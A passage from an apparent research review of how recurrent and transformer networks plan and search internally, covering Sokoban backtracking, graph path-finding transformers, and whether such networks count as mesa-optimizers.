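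Extension weights then lengthen these pieces one square at a time. A high value in a box-right channel raises the same channel's value one square to the right, where the box would be after the push, and one square to the left, where it would have been before. Taufeeque and colleagues call the first kind of weight forward and the second backward. Pieces that start at boxes grow forwards, and pieces that start at targets grow backwards, until the two meet. This resembles bidirectional search, a standard method that explores from the start and the goal at once. Bush and colleagues had already inferred bidirectional search from their probes, and the weights confirm that the network has a mechanism for it.

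Another set of weights links channels for different directions, which allows a route to turn. These weights are weaker than the ones that extend a route straight ahead, so a route usually turns only when it can't continue straight. Routes also tend to grow towards boxes and targets when the two are no more than 10 to 15 squares apart. The researchers do not know how the network produces this tendency.

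The extension weights alone would continue a route past its target and through walls. Stopping signals prevent this by adding negative values. In one example, the weights extend a box-right route onto the target at one end and the box at the other, and negative contributions from the image and from the channels that mark targets cancel these extensions. Walls also produce negative values.

A box can often leave a square in more than one direction. The short-term box channels for those directions then compete, because each subtracts from the others at that square. The strongest channel is reduced least, so it suppresses the others further until only it remains active. The researchers call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. In a level where a box can reach its target equally well by going down and then right or right and then down, both routes appear by the second tick. The down-first route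 wins by the end of the second move because the box-down channel reinforces itself slightly more than the box-right channel does. When the researchers set the weights between these two channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

Competition therefore removes steps from the plan even when nothing is wrong with them. Options also suppress one another in Hopfield and Tank's travelling salesman network. The long-term channels do not compete in this way, so a plan for later moves can remain while the network selects its current move.

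### A dead end on a 20 × 20 level

The best evidence for backtracking comes from a level that Taufeeque and colleagues built with a misleading branch. The board is 20 × 20, while the network trained on 10 × 10 boards. One route grows forwards from the box while another grows backwards from the target.

At square D1, the backward route can either continue up or turn left. If it continues up, the box will later come down to D1, so the extension raises the box-down channel. If it turns left, the box will arrive by moving right, so the extension raises the box-right channel. The straight-ahead weights are stronger, so box-down wins the competition. The route continues up until a wall blocks it at D2. It then turns left and continues along the box-right channel until it hits another wall at D3.

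At D3, where the route fails, the wall gives the box-right channel a strong negative value. The extension weights carry this value back along the route from D3 towards D2, just as they would carry a positive one. The box-down value at D1 weakens, and the box-right value there, which had been smaller, exceeds it. The backward route now extends left from D1, meets the route from the box and completes a correct plan. The negative value appears at step 5 of the level and the corrected route at step 9.

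The forward weights undo a route that the backward weights built. They carry values in the direction the box would move, which here is from D3, the newest square of the route, to D2 and on towards D1. They can therefore carry evidence of a problem at the route's tip back towards its root. The backward weights carry values the other way, so they can lengthen this route but can't prune it from the tip. For a route that grows from the box, the forward weights extend the route and the backward weights prune it.

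A simplified example has five squares in a row, labelled W, a, b, c and R from left to right. W is a wall, R leads to the target, and the box would move right along the row. A route has grown from R back to a, so a, b and c each have the value 1. W stays at −1 and R stays at 1. In every round, a, b and c each take the average of their two neighbours' previous values. The left neighbour's share represents the forward weights, and the right neighbour's share represents the backward weights. At c, another direction is available with a fixed strength of 0.7.

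| Round | Value at a | Value at b | Value at c | Stronger direction at c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | original route |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | original route |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | original route |
| 3 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | original route |
| 4 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | original route |
| 5 | −0.38 | 0.25 | 0.63 | alternative |

If each square copied only its right neighbour, all three values would stay at 1 and the wrong route would survive. The numbers are only illustrative, because the real network has many more channels and applies nonlinear functions to its sums. The example still shows that a single rule can both support a route and remove it, and that the switch at c happens because one number falls below another, without any instruction to go back.

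The example also shows that a value that weakens on its way back from a long dead end may arrive too faint to change the choice. With three squares between the wall and R, the value at c settles at 0.5. With six, it settles at about 0.71, so the alternative at 0.7 never takes over. Depth-first search does not have this weakness, because it returns from a dead end of any length.

The negative value at D3 also seems to depend on the route having reached that square. The hidden state at a square is the product of an output gate and a squashed version of the cell state. At a wall, the output gate is strongly negative, but the other factor should be large only where the extension weights are pushing a route into the square. For example, with a gate of −0.9, the product is −0.72 if a route has arrived and the other factor is 0.8, but about −0.05 if no route has arrived and the other factor is 0.05.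 This is an inference from the network's equations, which a researcher could check by measuring the value at D3 before the route gets there.

If the inference is right, the strong failure signal from D3 would exist only because the Sokoban network's route went up at D1. This would meet the fourth condition, that the process examined a step because it was in the plan. In the one-way maze, by contrast, the values do not depend on the traveller's plan.

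### Forcing the negative values to be positive

To test the mechanism, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the values at the wall squares near D3 with their absolute values, making the negative ones positive. The network then continued the route through the wall instead of pruning it back, and it did not find the correct plan.

This shows that the negative values are necessary for solving the level, but not that their spread back along the route is. The same values stop the route at the wall and start the pruning, and the edit removed both functions. Once the route could pass through the wall, the activations contained no failure to trigger pruning. A narrower test would leave the wall's negative value intact and cut the forward weights only around the D2–D3 stretch. If the researchers' account is right, the route should then stop at the wall but not be pruned.

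They also ran the test on cases from 512 levels in which a planned square lost more than half its value in a single step after a neighbouring square had a negative value in the path channel. They made the negative value positive and counted a success if the planned square no longer weakened. This succeeded in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels (±5.0 points) and 48.9% in the short-term channels (±3.3 points).

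The researchers attribute the gap to negative values in short-term channels that have other causes, such as competition between directions and rules that keep boxes out of positions from which the level can't be solved. They expect the figure to rise if they filter out these cases. That is plausible, since reversing the sign of one neighbour wouldn't help a square whose value fell because a competing direction on the same square was stronger.

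The gap affects the case for search more than this explanation suggests. Short-term channels hold the moves the agent is about to make, so a step dropped from them is the clearest case of one that had guided its behaviour. The evidence for the pruning mechanism is strongest in the long-term channels, such as the box-right channel in the D1–D3 example, and their contents usually have to move into short-term channels before the agent acts on them. The guidance condition is therefore less well supported for this mechanism than for the plan as a whole.

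The test replaces the negative value with a positive one, which the extension weights also spread to the neighbouring square as support. The planned square might therefore stay active even if the negative value hadn't caused its decline. Setting the value to zero would separate the two effects. The researchers also selected cases that already had a negative neighbour, so the result shows how often that neighbour mattered when it was present, not what share of all dropped steps the mechanism explains. It also doesn't show whether the dropped routes were bad or whether a better one replaced them.

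### Backtracking or spreading values

Taufeeque and colleagues call the process backtracking, and the D1–D3 level fits that description well. The network commits to one direction at a junction before anything shows where it leads. When the route meets an obstacle, a signal returns to the junction, and the network tries a direction that lost the first competition. The failure condition holds because the wall was there from the start, but the network's activations registered it only when the route reached it. The live-alternative condition also holds because nothing had ruled out turning left at D1.

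The same events can also be described as propagation. At every tick, every square follows the same local rule, which spreads positive values from boxes and targets and negative values from obstacles, and competition selects the larger value at each square. No part of the described mechanism stores a list of options or marks one as tried. The researchers compare the path channels to a value function, which planning programs use to score how good a state or action is. They describe a route's value as an equilibrium that emerges as values flow along it in both directions.

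This description leaves out that the network makes a guess and takes it back, which propagation does not do. At D1 the network prefers going up because its straight-ahead weights are stronger, not because of any fact about the level. It extends the route based on that preference and later abandons it, so the route is a guess, even though a spreading rule both adds and removes it. Bellman-Ford, by contrast, never records a distance that doesn't belong to a real route.

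The lack of a record of failed routes is a more serious problem for the backtracking reading. The network doesn't need one in the D1–D3 level, because the left turn works and box-right, once it wins at D1, keeps box-down suppressed. But suppose D1 had three exits and the first two were dead ends. Depth-first search would cross off the first, then the second, and take the third. In the network, the wall's signal against the first exit would probably fade once its route had gone, since the signal seems to depend on the route's presence. When the second exit weakened, the first might recover and win again. A level like this would directly test whether the network keeps failed exits ruled out, and the result would matter more than whether the process is called backtracking.

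In one level, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues' agent keeps trying to push two boxes onto one target, which suggests that the network can repeat itself. This is only weak evidence about what the activations record, because the repetition is in the agent's behaviour, not in a plan on an unchanged board.

The experiment with the 13-square and 7-square routes shows how the network compares options when neither has failed. The network chose the longer route when both were two squares short of the target. Taufeeque and colleagues then changed the start so that the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one still had two, and the network chose the shorter route. So it favours the route that connects first, regardless of total length, and if both connect at the same time, the one that arrives with the higher value.

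In ordinary play this usually produces short routes, because a route grows by about one square per layer and a short one connects sooner. No activation has to represent a route's length for this to happen. Similarly, when a wave spreads from the start, the first path to reach the goal is the shortest.

The result counts against treating the activations as a full evaluation of finished plans. It also supports the search interpretation without relying on revision, because in this experiment the network extends two candidate routes at once and settles on one, which fits the loose definition of search. The D1–D3 level shows a smaller version of this, since the rejected direction stays available in a weakened form at the junction. The network therefore combines parallel candidates with some repair of bad guesses, which doesn't closely match either breadth-first or depth-first search.

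### Larger boards and other networks

The unmodified network fails on large boards because values fade with distance. It solves zig-zag levels, where the path runs back and forth along parallel alleys, only up to 15 × 15. It solves the D1–D3 level at 20 × 20 but not at 30 × 30 or 40 × 40.

Taufeeque and colleagues tried to fix this by multiplying the weights that update and maintain the hidden state by a constant. The main text of the revised paper reports that a factor of 1.4 keeps longer routes stable, but the appendix reports that the network solves zig-zag levels up to 25 × 25 and the D1–D3 level up to 40 × 40 with a factor of 1.2. According to the appendix, using 1.4 on the 40 × 40 level makes the plan get stuck in a loop, other squares change rapidly and at random, and the network no longer backtracks. These detailed results suggest that 1.2 works on this level and 1.4 is too strong.

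Success at 1.2 supports the researchers' explanation, because slightly stronger extension weights carried the same process much further. At 1.4, squares in a closed loop can probably keep reinforcing one another's values because nothing marks them as already visited. A depth-first search that remembers visited squares can't loop this way. Training never produced weights that strong, so the loop shows how the mechanism can fail rather than how the trained network behaves.

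The failure at 1.4 also suggests that pruning depends on a balance. If the values are too weak, routes fade before they connect, and if they are too strong, negative signals may fail to remove a wrong route. Training on 10 × 10 boards would have tuned this balance only for short distances.

In the first version of the paper, Taufeeque and colleagues analyzed a single network. They were fairly confident that other DRC(3,3) networks trained on Sokoban would work the same way, because several teams had independently trained such networks and found similar abilities, but they could not prove it. For the revised version, they examined four more networks trained from different random starting points. They checked these for path channels, extension weights and competition between directions, but did not repeat the pruning test.

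Evidence from five networks supports the mechanisms that build routes and choose between them, but the detailed evidence for pruning by negative values comes from one. Such pruning may well occur in other networks, because it needs only extension weights that run both ways and negative values at obstacles. Bush and colleagues also saw routes replaced in a network they trained themselves, but their pictures don't show what caused this, and competition alone could have removed some of those routes.

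### The claim to have found a mesa-optimizer

The team called the network a mesa-optimizer in the 2024 post *Pacing Outside the Box*, before it understood the mechanism. The post added that the network might not behave as a utility maximizer, a system that consistently acts to get the highest score on some measure. The 2025 paper bases the claim on the network's internal process. Taufeeque and colleagues write that their work answers the question of whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist "in the affirmative", and point to the planning process and the learned value function.

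The strength of the claim depends on what counts as optimization. In the slides for their conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues define search or optimization as considering many plans and picking the best one by some criterion. They call the network a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer and, with appropriate caution, say it has "sort of a value function".

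The network satisfies part of the definition. It represents possible routes, extends them using learned knowledge of how boxes move, and keeps the one with the highest value. In the cases the researchers analyze, however, the network compares two routes or two directions at a junction. Their results don't show how many alternatives it considers on a typical level.

The values of single routes also don't fully reflect the quality of a whole plan. A conventional Sokoban program searches through complete positions, but the network treats each box separately, and each layer keeps its own version of the plan and its values. A route can score well for one box and still prevent another from reaching its target. Competition at shared squares and the rules against hopeless positions resolve some of these conflicts, but no single value ranks one complete solution above another. This is consistent with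 the work of Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, who did not find separate values for different plans.

The definition by Hubinger and colleagues is harder to meet because it requires the system to represent its objective explicitly. The best candidates for an explicit goal are the eight channels that mostly mark targets, which help to stop routes at the right squares. The path channels, which supposedly hold the value, also hold the plan itself, so the network has no separate standard for evaluating plans. Arguably, though, a goal can be explicit without having its own channel, as long as researchers can identify it and predict what the network will do with it.

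Taufeeque and colleagues identify one difference between the network's values and its training reward. Training subtracted 0.1 for every step, so a route with six extra pushes lost at least 0.6 more reward from the pushes alone, yet the path channels did not distinguish between routes of 13 and 7 squares. The researchers call this harmless, but an auditor who looked only at the values would conclude that the network is indifferent to length. In fact, it usually finds short routes because they connect first. This effective preference comes partly from how fast values spread, so the auditor would have to study that process too.

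In the same line of research, *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends* calls its maze-solving network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but notes that its range of goals is too narrow to support many conclusions about more capable systems. The Sokoban network would meet that standard even if it never revised a plan. A stricter standard would require that the network's goal can be separated from its routes. Researchers could test this by moving a target's mark inside the network, both in the target channels and in the signals that come from the image, while leaving the image unchanged. If the routes then ended at the new square and avoided obstacles on the way, the network would have a goal that researchers could locate and change, which they would need to do to check or correct it.

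## Path-finding transformers that only extend

The Sokoban network applies the same weights at every tick, so a value can travel out along a route and a failure signal can travel back. A transformer makes one pass through a fixed stack of layers for each token it writes, and each layer adds its output to a running total at every position in the text. A later layer could cancel an earlier layer's output by adding its opposite, but it doesn't have to. Researchers have reverse-engineered several small transformers that find paths in graphs (sets of nodes joined by edges), and in most of them information about routes seems only to accumulate.

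### Climbing a tree from the goal

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (2024), Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer with one attention head per layer to find paths in trees. A tree has one root, every other node has one parent, and a node without children is a leaf. Each tree had 16 nodes, with at most two children per node. The prompt listed the 15 edges in shuffled order, followed by the goal, which was always a leaf, and the root. The network had to write the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 trees it had not seen.

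Suppose the root R has two children, A and K, and the path to the goal runs R–A–B–G. The head in the first layer copies each parent to the position of its child, so the position of G holds the edge from B to G. The network also copies the goal to the last position, where it will make its prediction. The head in the second layer finds the edge whose child is G and copies its parent, B, to the last position. The third layer finds the edge whose child is B and copies A, and the fourth finds R in the same way. The path currently ends at R, so the next node to write is A. Brinkmann and colleagues call the heads that move up the tree "deduction heads" and the procedure "backward chaining".

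Probe results support the copying steps. A probe for reading a whole edge from the child's position has an F1 score of 0.11 before the first layer and 1.00 after it. To test the climb, the researchers used causal scrubbing, which swaps activations between inputs that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right. If the third layer's head only writes the node two edges above the goal, its output can be replaced with its output on any other tree that has the same node in that place. These swaps preserved close to 100% of the network's performance on paths of up to five edges, one for each layer after the first. This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, because performance would drop if the swapped output carried other information the network used.

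On longer paths, the climb from the goal runs out of layers before it reaches the current node. The network partly makes up for this by climbing from several other nodes at the same time. It stores these climbs in what the researchers call register tokens, which are positions whose tokens it no longer needs, such as commas. If the last position holds B–C–G and a register token holds A–E–B, the network can merge them at B into A–E–B–C–G. A probe read the expected pieces from the register tokens with an F1 score of 92.8%. Replacing the register tokens' contents with those from another tree had no effect on paths of up to four edges and hardly any at five, but it clearly hurt performance on longer ones.

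For long paths, the network also has a fallback that raises the score of any child of the current node that has children. The heads in the last two layers attend to every edge except those leading out of the current node, and each edge they attend to lowers its child's score and raises its parent's. The scores of most leaves therefore only fall, while the scores of nodes in the middle of the tree rise and fall by about the same amount. The score of a child of the current node isn't lowered, because the heads skip the edge that leads to it, and it rises if that child has children. This is a sensible heuristic, since a goal several edges away can't be reached through a leaf. It also works well on long paths, which use many of the 16 nodes and leave few for side branches.

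The climb involves no choices because each node has only one parent, whereas anyone walking down from the root has to pick A or K without knowing which leads to G. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to make the task easy enough for a single layer. The paper proves that gradient descent can teach a one-layer transformer to write out the path from the goal to the root, and then write it again in reverse. One attention head finds the next node, and another detects when the path has reached the root and the reversal should begin. The reversal changes the order of the nodes but removes none of them.

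The pieces that Brinkmann and colleagues found at the register tokens, such as A–E–B, are also correct statements about the tree whether or not they lie on the way to the goal, so an irrelevant piece can stay where it is. The only guess is the fallback. If both children of the current node have children, the fallback can't tell them apart, and the network may write the wrong one. It can't take that back, because it was trained to write only finished paths. Revision would therefore help only after the last layer has run.

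This evidence is incomplete because the researchers trained the network on shuffled edge lists but analysed it only on lists ordered from the leaves up to the root. They report that other orders seem to produce similar mechanisms, with some differences, such as which tokens act as registers.

### Merging sets of reachable nodes

In a directed graph, edges can be followed in one direction only, and unlike in a tree, a node can have several parents. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directed graphs without cycles. Given the edges, a start and a goal, the network had to name the next node on a path to the goal, and any valid path counted. They present this as a basic form of proof search, in which each edge is a rule such as "if Alice has fur, then Alice sheds" and the path is the proof.

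They measured difficulty by lookahead, which is roughly the number of steps a searcher has to follow from the start before it can tell the right branch from the wrong ones. If every wrong branch ends after one step, for example, the lookahead is 1 however far away the goal is. Randomly generated graphs almost always have a lookahead of 1 or 2, and a network trained on them did poorly at larger lookaheads, even ones such as 5 that occurred in its training data. Another network trained on star graphs, which have a central start and several equally long branches, did reasonably well on some other graphs but less well on random ones.

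The researchers then built a balanced set of graphs in which all lookaheads up to 20 were equally common and simple shortcuts did not work. A six-layer network trained on 883 million of these examples was nearly perfect on all three kinds of graph, with up to 41 nodes. When they limited the training lookahead to 12, the network also solved graphs with lookaheads of 13 and 14, but not larger ones.

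To see how the trained network works, Saparov and colleagues altered its attention weights one by one, identified those that affected the answer, and traced what information each one moved. They concluded that the network stores, for every node, the set of nodes it can reach. At each layer, the network locates a node at the edge of each set and adds that node's own set to it, so the distance each set covers can double with every layer. The same algorithm could also run in reverse, storing the nodes from which each node can be reached.

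Suppose a three-layer transformer is given a graph with two branches from the start S. One runs S–A–B–C–D–G to the goal G, and the other runs S–U–V–W–X–Y to a dead end. The first layer gives each node information about the nodes one edge away.

| After layer | Set stored at A | Set stored at C | Set stored at U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | C, D | U, V |
| 2 | A, B, C | C, D, G | U, V, W |
| 3 | A, B, C, D, G | C, D, G | U, V, W, X, Y |

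In the second layer, A takes in the set stored at B, which is {B, C}. In the third, it takes in the set stored at C, which by then includes G. A's reach grows from one edge to two and then four. G is now in A's set but not in U's, so the network can answer A. The network does as much work on the wrong branch as on the right one, and U's set stays complete after the answer is clear. The network doesn't need to delete anything, because U still leads to Y.

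If we add a node T with an edge to D, D has two parents, C and T, and only C can be reached from S. A network that climbs a single chain from G would have to choose between them at D, but one that stores sets can keep both. If it works backwards from G, it adds T to the set of nodes that can reach G, which does no harm.

The team looked for this algorithm on 2,000 inputs, 100 for each lookahead. An input counted as explained if an unbroken series of merges carried every node on the path from the first layer to the final answer. They report that the algorithm explains almost all examples for the trained networks and that the method did not find it in an untrained one. Many of the merges did not use the largest sets available, which the researchers attribute to the network having more layers than it needed. They think this also explains why training on lookaheads up to 12 did not carry over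 to much longer ones.

The method would probably have missed any removal, though. It sorted important attention operations into merges and copies from nodes reachable from the start or goal, and discarded everything else, which would include any operation that took a node out of a set. Saparov and colleagues also say that the network may use other algorithms or heuristics on some examples. Their results therefore show that merging is enough to connect the path to the answer, but not whether the network also removes anything.

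When eight-layer transformers were trained on a fixed 236 million examples, the share of training runs that learned the task shrank towards zero as the graphs grew. At 31 nodes, making the network larger did not reliably reduce the training it needed to find the solution. The networks failed to learn the algorithm, but the algorithm itself still works at these sizes, since storing one yes-or-no entry for every pair among 41 nodes takes only 1,681 entries.

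Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the lack of revision does not explain this. Saparov and colleagues trained transformers to write out a depth-first search, which can backtrack to earlier nodes. Three layers were enough to learn this at every graph size they tried, but these networks also struggled more as the graphs grew, and larger networks did not learn more easily for the same amount of computation.

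### Paths that stop short

The balanced training set let networks learn short lookaheads first and build on them. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) removed this help by training each model on star graphs of a single depth. The model saw no intermediate steps and had to name the first node on the right branch in a single pass. A small transformer trained from scratch learned to look three steps ahead but failed at four. Two large language models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, reached five after further training on the task. GPT-5.4, which could only be tested with examples in the prompt, reached seven with its written reasoning switched off. These figures are generous because a model passed a depth if it did detectably better than chance for at least one number of branches.

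Models trained at five steps could handle up to eight when tested, although models trained directly at six, seven or eight learned nothing. The five-step models had evidently learned a procedure that they could repeat a few more times than their training required. At depths beyond their training, their wrong answers were mostly nodes on the correct branch. A chain that starts at the goal and stops before it reaches the beginning would be expected to produce this error. A network that had committed to a wrong branch and failed to go back would more often name a node on that branch.

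Xu and colleagues say their small network uses a "backtracking strategy", meaning that its attention follows the path from the target back to the start, not that it returns to an earlier choice after a failure. They measured the share of attention to edges that fell on the correct path. When the network failed, this share was close to what evenly spread attention would give, and when it succeeded with three or more branches, the share was much higher. Under this report's definitions, the strategy is extension from the goal, and it involves no choices in star graphs because each node on a branch has one parent.

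With two branches, the network succeeded at three steps even though its attention was evenly spread. The researchers suggest that it may pick one branch at random, follow it, and choose the other by elimination if the first does not lead to the target. If so, this would be the clearest candidate for backtracking among these networks, since the network would replace a failed guess with an untried option. But attention would also be evenly spread if the network followed both branches at once, and the researchers did not test which happens. One could test this by altering the end of one branch partway through the computation and checking whether attention to the other branch increases in later layers.

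### A proof about what attention can reach

A chain that climbs from one node gains one edge per layer, whereas merged sets can double their reach with each layer. Attention can do better still. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) study the task of determining whether a path joins each pair of nodes in an undirected graph. They prove that a simplified transformer with L layers and suitable weights can do this perfectly on every graph with a diameter of up to 3^L, so three layers can handle a diameter of 27. The diameter is the largest distance between two connected nodes.

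The proof represents the graph as a table A, with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge or are the same node, and a 0 elsewhere. An entry in the k-th power of A is positive exactly when the two nodes are at most k edges apart. The network starts with h = [I, A], where I is the table that links each node only to itself. With the simplest choice of weights, and ignoring a scaling factor, the first layer computes

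(h hᵀ) h = (I + A²) [I, A] = [I + A², A + A³].

The highest power has gone from 1 to 3, and the next layer takes it to 9. Two nodes match if their sets overlap, so if each set reaches r edges, the nodes can be up to 2r edges apart. One node then copies the other's set, which reaches r edges further, for a total of 3r. The doubling algorithm gains less because each node copies from a node already in its own set.

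Each layer of this simplified network attaches its output to the existing state instead of adding it to a running total, so earlier results remain available to every later layer. Ye and colleagues also prove that no such network with non-negative weights can be right on every graph of diameter 3^L + 1. Part of the proof shows that a false positive, an entry linking two nodes that no path joins, carries through from any layer to the output because non-negative weights can't cancel it. So a network of this kind can't mark two nodes as connected and later undo it. This is as close as any of these results comes to proving that a network does not revise, but it assumes non-negative weights, and an ordinary transformer can have negative ones.

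In the researchers' experiments, trained two-layer and three-layer versions of the simplified network were reliable only for pairs of nodes within 9 and 27 edges of each other, respectively. When many training graphs were too large for the network, it learned a shortcut, predicting that two nodes are connected if both have many edges. An ordinary two-layer transformer trained on random graphs with 20 nodes was almost perfect on similar graphs but nearly always wrong on graphs made of two separate chains of ten nodes, although no path in those chains exceeds nine edges. Training only on graphs within the network's reach fixed much of this problem.

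The shortcut, like the leaf rule that Brinkmann and colleagues found, is a guess used where spreading information can't reach. Norvig's Sudoku solver checks its guesses, but neither of these transformers does, because they have no layers left for it.

### Networks that pass their state forward

Some transformers can run for longer because they feed their output back in as input. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, trained small transformers to say which of two candidate nodes can be reached from a given root in a directed graph. In the latent versions, the network produces six vectors, each computed from the one before, and then answers without ever turning the vectors into words. In the version they analysed most closely, the network no longer has access to the question when it writes the answer, so the answer depends only on the six vectors.

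All the networks trained on paths of three to six edges. On paths of seven to twelve, the latent networks did best, and the network trained to write out the shortest path step by step did worst. Its example paths contained no wrong turns, so it had learned to extend a route but not to abandon one. It also tended to choose its first step by how many edges a node had, a shortcut that happened to work in training.

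Cheng and Zhang tested the latent network by swapping two edges at a chosen depth so that the right answer changed, then copying a single vector from the run on the altered graph into the run on the original. Swaps near the root could redirect the answer from an early vector onwards, while deeper swaps did so only at later vectors, as expected if information spreads outwards from the root. They also cut the repeated part of the network from 20 components to 8 and kept 90.9% agreement with the full network on separate problems of seven to twelve edges. Removing those 8 components instead lowered the agreement to 52.7%, about chance for two candidates.

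It is harder to tell whether the vectors lose anything, because Cheng and Zhang describe the vectors' contents in two ways. In their account of the circuit, each step adds newly found nodes to the set the root can reach. But when they compared the vectors with the graph, they used the frontier, which is the set of nodes reached by paths of exactly a given length. If the root leads to a and b, and a also leads to b, the frontier is {a, b} after one step and {b} after two. The set of all nodes reached so far would still contain a.

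If the vectors do hold a frontier, each node will disappear from them at the step after it is reached, and a dead end will leave no successors in its place. On a probe this would look like pruning of a failed branch, but the same rule removes every other node. The network would not have preferred the dead end beforehand or compared it with anything. To find out which description is right, a researcher could check whether a probe can still read dead ends near the root from the last vectors.

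A looped transformer applies one block of layers many times, much as the Sokoban network reuses its weights. *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) trained such networks on a simpler task. The prompt lists the edges of a single 16-node cycle in shuffled order, and the network must output the node a given number of steps after the start. Each node has one successor, so every step is forced. A block of four layers applied eight times learned the task in all five training runs. An ordinary 32-layer transformer with eight times as many weights failed in all five runs at the same learning rate, but learned the task in four out of five at a lower one.

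Probes found the nodes of the walk appearing one after another. In most runs, the looped network advanced about one node per pass if it had enough passes, and several per pass if it did not. To check that the network uses these intermediate nodes, the researchers copied its state into a run on the same cycle with a different start. The second run then finished the first one's walk. In two of three training runs, this always worked when they copied the state after the second pass or later. In the third, it always worked only when they copied the state after the sixth pass or later.

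The looped networks do drop nodes from their state. Stopping the loop early and reading off its answer gave the current node and almost none of the earlier ones. Probes could still read a node for about two passes after the walk moved on from it. This removal has nothing to do with search, because the network drops a node only after moving on from it. The only real choice in the cycle is direction, since twelve steps forward lead to the same node as four steps back. One of the looped networks still took all twelve steps forward, so it does not seem to have compared the two directions.

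### Search on one definition, propagation on another

Saparov and colleagues call the growth of these sets a search, which the network runs from every node in parallel. By the revision criterion, the same process is propagation, because it derives the consequences of the listed edges by a fixed rule and never makes a guess that it could take back. Both descriptions fit the facts, and they conflict only if search must involve revision. Cheng and Zhang use both for a single network, calling its mechanism a "recurrent search algorithm" and its internal dynamics "forward reachability propagation".

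The definitions sort these networks as follows.

| Network | Considers alternatives and chooses | Revises a plan | Choices in the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brinkmann and colleagues, tree climber | no, except in the fallback | no sign of it | none when climbing from the goal |
| Saparov and colleagues, merged sets | yes | no sign of it | yes, but all options fit in memory |
| Ye and colleagues, connected pairs | no | impossible with non-negative weights | none |
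| Cheng and Zhang, latent vectors | yes, between two candidates | not settled | yes, but all options fit in memory |
| Sesodia and colleagues, looped walk | no | no, it only drops passed nodes | none, apart from the direction |

The loose definition of search, considering alternatives and choosing among them, separates networks that the revision criterion groups together. In the example with A and U, the merging network computes where both branches lead and picks the one that reaches the goal. The tree climber never follows a second branch, at least on paths of up to five edges. Its register tokens hold other pieces of the tree, but the network doesn't compare them and just uses the piece that overlaps with its chain. Vendrov's idea that search is a matter of degree also ranks the merging network higher, since it covers every node while the tree climber follows one line.

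Bush and colleagues require more of a planner than finding a correct path, and the tree climber does not meet their standard. The path it builds determines its output, but it has nothing to evaluate because a chain that starts at the goal is always correct. The merging network comes closer because it predicts where each option leads, but its options don't change the graph the way a push changes a Sokoban board.

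A retargeting test would not help much here. The network of Ye and colleagues receives no start or goal, since it answers for every pair of nodes at once. The others receive a start or a goal in the prompt and can handle new ones, so they all pass, including the looped network that only follows forced steps. This fits the complaint that fixed procedures for solving equations also pass the test.

The revision criterion also requires a plan to revise, and the merging network may not have one. Its sets describe the whole graph without favouring any route, and it may choose between A and U only at the end, when it produces its answer. The tree climber's chain from the goal is a partial plan in the full sense, since it consists of future moves and determines the next one, and it only grows. The tree climber is therefore the clearer example of a network that extends a plan without revising it,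 while the merging network is a better example of search without a plan.

### Whether the tasks gave a reason to revise

The restricted claim that search needs revision applies only to networks that face unforced choices and can't hold all the options at once. None of these tasks meets both conditions within a single pass. Trees and cycles can be solved without any choice. Directed graphs offer choices, but a table of which nodes can reach which is small enough to hold all at once. These networks are therefore consistent with the restricted claim but don't test it. They are counterexamples only to the broader claim that every network that chooses among alternatives must revise.

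Ma and Sojoudi (2026) make a similar distinction between tasks in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*. They write that the need for genuine search is "largely absent" in trees, where at most one path joins two nodes. In directed graphs with branches, cycles and dead ends, they argue, a successful algorithm has to keep track of visited nodes and decide when to go back. This requirement applies to the kind of search they study, which visits one node at a time, but not to an algorithm that grows a set of reached nodes, because returning to a node through a cycle leaves the set unchanged.

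Ma and Sojoudi's own construction combines the two approaches. The transformer writes out a depth-first search node by node, including its steps back. They prove that two layers are enough and that training can produce this behavior. To tell which nodes it has visited, the network has to distinguish 2^N possible sets in a graph of N nodes. With more layers, it can also check before each move whether the goal lies within 1 + 2^(k−3) edges, where k is the number of layers. This distance is 2 for three layers and 9 for six. The network expands sets of reachable nodes within each pass and backtracks in the text it writes. Looking further ahead avoids some wrong turns, although they do not claim that it always shortens the search.

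To give a path-finding transformer a reason to revise inside a single pass, a researcher would need a task in which routes that reach the same node can't safely be merged. One option is to ask for a path that visits every node exactly once, because two partial paths that end at the same node may have used up different nodes. With 41 nodes, there are about 4.5 × 10¹³ combinations of an end node and a set of visited nodes, compared with 1,681 entries in the table of reachable pairs. No network of the sizes studied here could hold them all. If a network still solved such puzzles well, and the puzzles gave few hints, it would have to be dropping options and recovering from its mistakes, or using a shortcut that its designers had missed. A looped transformer would be the natural choice, since it can be given more passes as the puzzles get harder.

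## Maze and Sudoku networks that prune or change their answers

Most path-finding transformers only add to their partial answers, but some networks that solve mazes and Sudoku remove parts of an answer or replace one complete answer with another. A Sudoku grid is not a sequence of moves, so this section treats the digits a network has filled in as the steps of its plan. Whether such a network searches depends on why it removes a square or digit.

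### A maze network that errs like dead-end filling

DT-Net is a recurrent network that takes a picture of a maze and returns a picture of the route. It can run for more rounds on larger mazes. Bansal and colleagues developed it and trained it on small mazes without loops, in which the start square had exactly one open neighbour. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, tested it on 100 mazes of this kind at each of ten sizes, from 9 × 9 to 99 × 99. It solved all of them when run for 3,000 rounds.

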